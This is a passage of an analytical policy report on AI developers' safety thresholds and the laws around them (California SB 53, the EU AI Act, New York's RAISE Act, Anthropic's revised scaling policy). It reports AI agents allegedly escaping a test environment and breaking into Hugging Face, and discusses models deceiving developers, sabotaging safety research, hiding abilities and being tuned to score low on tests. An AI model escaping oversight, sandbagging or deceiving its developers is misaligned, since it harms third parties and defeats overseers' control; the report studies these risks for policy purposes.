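The word "approaches" is broad enough that a company that uses no outside evaluators could probably satisfy the item on third parties by writing that it does all its testing itself. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to mitigating catastrophic risks and then do what it described. That is weaker than a requirement to mitigate those risks, which is how *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the law.

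SB 53 requires the framework to address catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model evading control, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law does not specify which test result would indicate such a risk.

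The definition lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". Larkfield could therefore disregard information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. Several companies count rival models when they measure uplift, meaning how much danger their own model adds. SB 53 lets them keep doing so in their thresholds because they write those themselves.

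The law is stricter about timing. A large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If SB 53 had been in force and had covered Nova Premier, a two-month delay would have violated it. "Deploy" includes making a model available to a third party, so a company generally can't wait until a customer preview ends to publish the report. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Amazon might invoke this exemption for the Nova Forge customers who train custom versions of its models. The summaries don't have to include scores, and the developer may redact trade secrets and details that threaten security, as long as it describes what it removed and why.

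A new report is also due for a "substantially modified" model, but the company explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. A dispute over Google's Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, shows how much can depend on that decision. After an update in February 2026, Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google for new risk evaluations, as Gallagher reports in the group's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google replied that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, which Google had not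 said.

Companies may also rewrite their frameworks. After a material change, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It does not have to give notice beforehand, so the law would not obviously stop Larkfield from raising its threshold from 50% to 60% in the same week that a model scored 55%. By the time Larkfield published the change and its justification, the model could already be on sale.

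The duty to comply can make a company's binding promises weaker than its voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the framework is much thinner than the policy and has risk tiers with no binding safeguards attached, while the detailed commitments stayed in the policy, which Anthropic did not submit for legal compliance. A company has an obvious reason to do this when it can be penalized only for breaking its binding promises.

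According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential.

### Europe: a regulator that can look for itself

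The EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Like SB 53, the act sets no test score above which a model is considered too dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, one tenth of California's, determines which providers have these duties.

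The act differs from SB 53 in requiring companies to mitigate risks. Larkfield could follow its framework fully and still violate the act if its safeguards were inadequate. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal from the market. The fines are also much larger. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum penalty.

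The safety chapter of the Code of Practice adds detail to some of the act's general requirements. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Seoul commitments had no such list. A signatory sends its framework and a model report to the Commission's AI Office, but publishes only summaries, and only where they are needed to deal with systemic risk. The regulator may therefore know far more than the public about why a company considered a model safe.

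The code is stricter about outside evaluation than any of the companies' frameworks, which generally promise it "where appropriate". Signatories may skip it only if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite a proper search. Companies could interpret both exceptions generously, because they make the initial case for using them.

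Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. It still has to show that its evaluations meet the state of the art, but without the code's text as an agreed reference. Apple and Nvidia were not on the Commission's first list of signatories.

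### New York and Illinois

New York came close to adopting an external standard. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Larkfield's 40% could have led to a lawsuit under that rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments replaced the prohibition with duties close to California's. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery.

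Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An audit could catch a company that ran fewer tests than it had promised, which an outsider reading a summary would miss. It would be much less useful against a weak framework. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance document, because the document was "designed to be easy to pass". AI safety testing has no equivalent of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent body that writes the rules financial auditors apply, under the oversight of a federal regulator.

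Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher quotes as a critic of prescriptive rules, says SB 53's lack of detail is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to settle on the best standards. That is a good reason not to write a virology score into a statute. But an expert body could set the score and update it as tests improve, so Ball's argument gives less support to letting the company choose it.

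### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A company's duty to follow its own framework came into dispute within six weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the launch as the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, though the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

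The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without misalignment safeguards that a High rating required. These are measures to stop the model itself from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did have safeguards against misuse by customers. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Those measures would do little to stop a model from acting against OpenAI's instructions while working inside the company.

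OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's system card. By its reading, the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts had confirmed this. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied with SB 53.

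The reading has some logic, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage. But OpenAI published the clarification with the model that benefited from it. The condition also depends on an ability that OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

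SB 53's good-faith exception covers what a company says about its compliance, but not a failure to comply. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own interpretation might protect it from liability for saying it had complied, but not for failing to apply the safeguards.

No court has had to decide the dispute. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the suit it brought against OpenAI nine months later centred on a different incident. For now, the dispute mainly shows that outsiders can use a published framework to make a precise accusation but have no way to get a ruling on it, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

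A numerical limit leaves less room for this type of argument but doesn't remove it. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published its rule against deploying a model that was dishonest more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI could not dispute that the score exceeded the limit, so it argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

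### When a claim about testing is deceptive

Much of what companies say about testing appears in advertisements, interviews and statements to investors, where older laws apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, and a company that advertises a particular test result must have the test to support it.

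Investors who sue for securities fraud must show, among other things, that the company misstated a fact that a reasonable investor would have considered important. Courts generally dismiss claims based on vague praise, which they call "puffery", because it is too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. The statement "We are committed to safety" usually counts as puffery.

The line between puffery and fact is clearest in *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed*, a false-advertising case between competitors that a federal appeals court in California decided in 1997. Although it was not a securities case, it depended on the same distinction. The defendants had advertised a slow-growing grass with the slogan "Less is More" and the claim "50% Less Mowing". The court regarded the slogan as puffery. The mowing claim was specific and measurable, and the defendants said that tests supported it,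 so their competitor could challenge it by showing that the tests were too unreliable to establish the result.

Suppose Larkfield tells customers that it tests "rigorously" and that its safeguards withstood 10,000 attacks. To sue over the first claim, a customer has to persuade a court that "rigorously" has a definite meaning. To sue over the second, the customer needs Larkfield's test log. If the log records only 9,000 attacks, or one that succeeded, the claim is false. Even if the count is right, an expert could testify that the attacks were near-copies of one another and proved very little. Amazon's phrase "rigorous testing" is much closer to the slogan than to the mowing claim.

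The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the good-faith exception to the bill's rule on misleading statements among the changes that narrowed it. The exception is sensible for an honest error in a difficult test, but it also means the state would need evidence about what the company knew or should have known, and that evidence is usually in the company's internal records.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

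Vague assurances can become risky when a company adds details about how it works. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over such attacks and reports that it accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely.

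The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's assurances with its conduct. OpenAI allegedly told the public that it ran experimental tests in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations. A claim of "constant oversight" is easier to disprove than one of "rigorous testing", because an unobserved escape lasting days would contradict it.

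The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 does not fit the event well, because most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and a break-in at a technology company may cause none of these. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the state would need 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. It might reach that number quickly if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

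The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could impose a standard for safe testing that SB 53 does not contain. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

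### The federal review that nobody outside can read

No federal statute requires companies to publish a framework. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a law overriding them. SB 53 would give way to such a law because, by its own terms, it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The September 2026 White House accord is voluntary and does not replace any of these rules.

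The federal government has instead arranged to examine models privately. In June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to design a review of frontier models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the review framework was due in early August and that the White House decided to keep it secret. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a company may legally decline the review.

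De Mooy doubts that participation is voluntary in practice, because companies probably expect refusing to hurt them more than complying. While officials were developing the framework, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a limited group for two weeks, and the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Developers that saw this happen to a competitor have good reason to cooperate.

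The review could be thorough, since government testers may have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack. There is a strong case for keeping their test questions secret, but without published criteria, a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will qualify for review, and the public can't tell what a model has to do to pass. The order also doesn't specify when the 30 days begin or what happens if they run out. De Mooy also notes that companies could tell customers that their models had completed the review. That would sound more specific than "rigorous testing", but customers couldn't find out which tests the government had run or whether any result would have stopped the release.

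The threshold can be public even if the tests are secret. De Mooy points out that for decades the government published the encryption strengths and computer speeds that brought a product under export controls, but kept its assessment methods classified.

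## How companies changed their thresholds in 2026, and whether thresholds should be fixed

Laws that let each company write its own thresholds also let it change them. Anthropic revised its safety framework five times between February and July 2026, and Google revised its own in April. Some of the new wording is more exact, but Anthropic also withdrew its best-known promise, to stop if it could not make a model safe enough.

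### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promise grew out of METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which proposed that each developer specify how capable a model it could safely handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic used to present its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

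Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, does not contain that commitment. Anthropic now keeps two lists. The first covers what it will do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The second covers measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now on the second list.

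Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. An April revision made explicit that the company may also pause in other circumstances, but does not require it to.

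Anthropic's old promise also had an exception. In 2023, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund therefore regard the old commitments as conditional in principle. They also say that Anthropic's starting point has changed from strong safeguards that it might lower to weaker ones that it might raise.

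Suppose Anthropic's next model could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, and the stronger safeguards were not ready. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to wait or invoke the exception. Under the new one, it may release the model with protections at the existing level, extended to more uses, and defend the decision in a public report. This makes the answer to question 6 of the ten (what the company does after a dangerous result) less exact.

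Questions 8 and 9, on timing and publication, have better answers. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report on its public models and on internal models that pose significant additional risks, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in the company's governance, asks for one, though that review need not be public. It must also arrange one if a model has passed the threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed so much from the public report that readers cannot judge its conclusions. About once a year, Anthropic will also hire an external auditor to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

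### What happened to the thresholds

The table compares the main thresholds in three editions of the policy.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work; a higher level for "dramatic acceleration" | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the rate of AI progress |
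| New chemical and biological weapons | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | Significant help to, for example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Replacing the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, with no threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The timing of the change to the AI research threshold looks suspicious. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A model with this ability would have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy removed this threshold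 and kept only the higher one.

Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the threshold did not require one. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had spent about a year pushing for it, so it was not a sudden response to one model. But the rewrite spared Anthropic from deciding whether the next model had crossed the lower threshold.

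Anthropic took two more attempts to define the remaining threshold. "Two years of progress in one" could have meant that AI doubled researchers' productivity or that it doubled the pace of progress, and in April Anthropic chose the second meaning. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a numerical example. If computing power grows threefold in a normal year and more efficient methods contribute another threefold gain, the total gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and automation must be a plausible cause.

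In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research while other obstacles hold progress to its usual pace. Suppose a chip shortage would have reduced the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, and AI research tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that the trend could just continue in this case, and that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration. The answer to question 5, what result is too dangerous, is now more exact for AI research, and it permits a more capable model than the entry-level threshold did.

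When Anthropic reworded its biological threshold in May, it made one part harder for a model to meet and another part easier. The model now has to be able to replace a world-leading specialist, rather than just give "significant" help. But the harm now has to be only as bad as COVID-19, whereas in February it had to be far worse. Anthropic also suggests comparing the risk with that in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases in risk from successive models add up.

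Version 3.0 gives a narrower answer to question 2, on which harms the company tests for. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, and Williams and Freund note that it doesn't explain why. It also dropped cyberattacks, for which Anthropic had never set a threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic still evaluates cyber capabilities but hasn't committed to applying safeguards if the results are bad. The new category of sabotage covers models that could, for instance, tamper with the training of their successors.

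### The other companies

Google made its thresholds somewhat more exact on 17 April, when Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" below its critical levels because significant risks may appear before severe ones. The new levels apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to AI research, and to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Google also promised stronger protection against theft for models that reach a misuse threshold. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, the new standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups.

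Elsewhere, the framework depends more on judgement. Google's 2025 rule on internal use of models that speed up AI research covered large-scale deployments, while the new text covers "high-risk" ones. The change could bring in a small, dangerous project or leave out a large one that Google considers harmless. Google may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. If Google moved an alert from 50% to 55% after a model scored 52%, outsiders would not know, because Google does not publish the values. Google says it leaves room for judgement because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing.

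The evidence on OpenAI and Meta is less direct. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index accused both, along with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, of weakening or dropping promises to pause near a danger threshold. Axios does not quote the old and new wording or date the changes, so some may be older than 2026. OpenAI's critics say it narrowed the practical effect of its framework in February 2026 with a clarification published alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Comparing editions of the framework would not reveal a change of that kind.

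It is unclear whether Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia or xAI changed their thresholds in 2026. The reviewers did not accuse them, but this proves little. The index covers nine companies, and the eight that Axios names do not include Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia. xAI is among the eight, but neither it nor Amazon had promised to halt development, so they had no such promise to withdraw. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks it compared in 2025, including Microsoft's and Nvidia's but not Amazon's or xAI's. Amazon's 2026 report on Nova 2.0 Lite covers the same three risk areas as its 2025 framework, which suggests that those thresholds were still in place.

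### Young science and misplaced thresholds

One of Anthropic's reasons for loosening its policy is that it cannot always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the same tests do not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more capable models were available by the time the trial finished.

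This is a real difficulty, but a company can decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive result. Larkfield, the invented company, could promise to release a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its virology score is below 45%. The model would then have to score 38% or less on a 200-question exam, or 42.8% or less on a 2,000-question exam. A model whose true score was 40% would meet this condition only about three times in ten on the short exam, but more than 99 times in 100 on the long one. Larkfield would have a reason to test more thoroughly instead of arguing about its rule.

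A longer test does not settle whether a high score means a model would really help someone with a weapon. Anthropic's conduct suggests a rule for such cases, which is to strengthen safeguards when a company can no longer make a good enough case that the risk is low. Anthropic activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards for that reason in May 2025. A company can set this burden of proof in advance without knowing exactly where the danger begins, though it will sometimes restrict a harmless model. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

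Early thresholds can also be wrong. In 2023, Anthropic planned to require stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify stronger safeguards, and that reaching the threshold should only lead to further tests. It also stopped requiring tests every three months, which had led to rushed work, and dropped a sixfold safety margin that it could not measure reliably. Karnofsky adds that when staff find a rule unreasonable, they may follow its wording but neglect its purpose. He worries that Anthropic concentrated on preventing theft of its models at the expense of routine security.

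These examples support letting companies correct their rules, but they do not show that vague rules would have been better. Anthropic's policy stated its safety margin as a number, so the company could discover that the margin was unworkable. Nobody can find a similar error in a phrase such as "material uplift", because the company can interpret it to fit whatever it decides.

Karnofsky also gives evidence for firm commitments. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) without something very much like its policy, because the work required many busy teams to cooperate. That requirement was clear and achievable. The next level of safeguards was daunting and largely undefined, and the urgency disappeared. So a fixed requirement seems to work best when a company knows what it has to build.

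### A company that stops alone

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This assumes Anthropic is safer than the companies that would overtake it. That may be true, but every developer can believe the same about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will pause.

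The argument also concerns what a company does after a dangerous result, so it doesn't justify vagueness about which results are dangerous. Anthropic accepts part of this distinction, promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. METR's 2023 proposal went further by requiring a developer that continued past its own limit because of reckless competitors to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who helped develop the proposal, now thinks this language was too strong, because the evidence will rarely show such a clear danger.

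A promise to stop if others do is a reasonable answer to the problem of stopping alone, but it works only if the companies can observe one another. Anthropic's condition requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to prove its safeguards are strong. The chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anthropic could therefore be free to proceed about two times in three, even though most of its competitors were careful.

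Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing limits with results that outsiders can check. Anthropic's argument against acting alone therefore also supports more exact thresholds across the industry. Anterola and colleagues, who propose common minimum thresholds, warn that when one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable limit, others come under pressure to match it. Karnofsky doubts that coordination is realistic and does not consider it a key goal of these policies. If coordination is unrealistic, though, promises that depend on competitors' safeguards will rarely have any effect.

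Rivals also need to believe that a promise will last. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* writes that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a question of trust for the same reason. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

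Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They are right that a promise nobody believes offers no protection. But an honest statement that Anthropic may proceed also gives competitors a reason not to hold back their own models.

### Secret tests and public limits

Companies have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since questions about weapons could guide an attacker and leaked questions can spoil a refusal test. Neither reason applies to the score that would stop a release. xAI published its limit of one answer per 20 restricted questions without publishing the questions. Larkfield could announce that it will hold back any model that scores above 50% on a private exam, and share the exam with an external evaluator.

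A published limit gives developers a score to stay under. If a score of 50% stops a release, a team under pressure may adjust its model until it scores 49%, or train it to do badly on questions like those in the exam. Evaluators can make this harder by writing new questions for each model. Hiding the limit from the public would not help much, since the company's staff would still know it.

Secrecy is easier to justify when the threshold itself contains dangerous detail, as with the list of capabilities that Anthropic shared only with selected organisations. Even then, a company could publish how many capabilities are on its list and how many a model may have, while keeping their descriptions private.

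### Judging one's own case

The danger of flexible wording is that a company will interpret it, or change it, when a finished model is waiting for release. Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The revised standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees capable of stealing the model. The explanation is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

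Even an honest company would often revise its rules when a model comes close to a threshold, because that is when it learns the threshold is ambiguous. The timing of a revision therefore cannot show whether the company has learned something or is making an excuse. To tell which, outsiders would need to see the test results and the company's internal reasons, but Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private tests that nobody else can verify.

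Fixing the threshold removes only part of this problem. The company can no longer move the limit, but it still decides whether a model has crossed it, and it has a reason to decide that the model hasn't if crossing the limit would have serious consequences for the company. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's risk assessments were subject to this pressure under the old policy. This is an argument against a fixed threshold if the company alone runs and interprets the tests, and for giving an external evaluator access to the model and publishing the result beside the limit.

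### Changing a threshold with notice

A company could keep its thresholds open to correction but make them hard to change for a particular model. It would announce any loosening in advance, give its reasons, publish an outside reviewer's opinion, and keep the old threshold for models already in testing. Stricter thresholds could take effect immediately.

Suppose Larkfield holds back models that score above 50% on its exam, and its new model scores 55%. Larkfield comes to think 60% would be a better limit and gives 60 days' notice of the change. The new limit will apply only to later models, so Larkfield must still improve its safeguards before releasing this one. Customers may therefore wait for a model that was already safe enough, but if Larkfield was rationalising, others have time to object before the looser limit applies to any model.

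Anthropic already does some of this. Its board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a public log records each change, usually with a reason. But Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and its rules for outside review cover Risk Reports, not policy changes. California's law is looser still, letting a company publish a change after making it.

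Notice periods would be awkward if companies kept revising their policies as often as they did in 2026. Anthropic published four revisions in the 134 days after version 3.0, so with 60 days' notice for each, some notice periods would have overlapped. An exemption for minor changes would help, but companies tend to describe their changes as minor. Anthropic called its April revision "mostly clarificatory", and OpenAI used a clarification to defend the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Even a neutral reader would struggle to classify Anthropic's new biological threshold, because it is looser in one respect and stricter in another. An outside reviewer would have to decide which changes need notice as well as whether the changes are justified.

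Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its Risk Reports, and the same is presumably true of changes to thresholds. Williams and Freund respond that a commitment to work with such organisations would help to create them. Anthropic already plans to hire a third party to check its procedures, and could begin by asking that party to comment on each proposed change to a threshold before it takes effect.

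## How researchers compare and score the companies

No established body reviews the companies' promises, so outsiders who want to compare them rely mostly on researchers who read and score the published documents. Five such comparisons include at least some of the large technology companies. Their results can look contradictory. For example, Amazon scores 67% in one and 18% in another.

### Scoring what companies disclose

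Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase in the text, and gave a company one point or none for each. Three indicators concern testing: whether the company does internal red-teaming, whether it does external red-teaming, and whether the red-teaming covers every risk area in the pledge. The researchers accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, which ruled out press reports and leaks.

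The published abstract by Wang and colleagues gives an average of 52%. The scores below come from the paper's table of indicators.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Red-teaming only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 35% |

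The total score is a poor measure of testing, because a company that did no red-teaming could still get 90%. Labelling AI-generated audio and images counts for more than red-teaming, with four indicators. Anthropic got all four points because it makes no models that produce audio or images.

The scores also depend on the choice to give each indicator the same weight. If the eight commitments were weighted equally instead, Amazon would fall to 61% and Microsoft would overtake Google.

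Some scores in the paper's text also differ from those in its table. Microsoft has 83% and Google 80% in the text, both higher than in the table. Palantir's score for protecting its models against theft is zero in the text but full marks in the table. Errors like these don't change the broad picture, in which OpenAI and Anthropic do well and Apple does badly, but they make small differences between companies unreliable.

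Amazon's red-teaming score depended heavily on one judgement. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon a point for internal red-teaming because its staff had manually tested systems including its Titan model. They gave it no point for external red-teaming because they found no relevant evidence. Yet when explaining a different score, they note that Amazon reported using external red-teaming but did not publish the results. They may have considered that report insufficient evidence. If they had accepted it, Amazon would have scored 67% for red-teaming, the same as Google and Meta.

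Amazon lost the third point because Wang and colleagues found no sign that it tested for self-replication or for the effects of connecting a model to tools. They gave Anthropic the point, although they mention only national security, CBRN weapons, and trust and safety in explaining why.

Two of the researchers scored every company independently, then the whole team discussed the disagreements. Before the discussion, the two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which the paper describes as substantial agreement. If both had awarded points at random about half the time, they would still have agreed on about 50%, so the actual rate is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company, while Google finished only three indicators ahead of Amazon. Discussion may have corrected many mistakes, but it can't show whether another team would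 have reached the same scores.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 39% for the other ten companies. Some of this gap comes from the scoring method, because members earned two of the information-sharing indicators largely by being members. But those two indicators can explain at most seven of the 35 percentage points.

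### When silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues give a company no point for an indicator if it publishes nothing on it, even if it did what it promised. Amazon scored 20 out of 30, or 67%. Judging by the reasons given, it missed eight of the other ten points because the researchers did not find enough evidence. If Amazon was in fact keeping its word on all eight, it was meeting 28 of the 30 indicators, or 93%. The 67% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many indicators Amazon met.

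Whether it is fair to mark a company down for silence depends on what it promised. Amazon lost another point because it had reported red-teaming without the results, which was a failure in itself because the White House commitments required companies to publish them. But no company had promised to describe in public how it detects employees who might steal a model, and there are security reasons not to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that for each indicator on protection against theft, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

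Researchers have a practical reason to count silence as failure. If they gave companies the benefit of the doubt, a company with poor practices would be safest publishing nothing. A third mark for "unknown" would avoid rewarding silence, and would let readers distinguish a company that had said nothing about external testing from one that had said it did none.

Wang and colleagues did not always accept companies' own claims about the commitments. Salesforce, for example, cited its reward programme for people who report security flaws but did not specify that the programme covered AI systems, so it got no point.

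### Checking whether a promise is there

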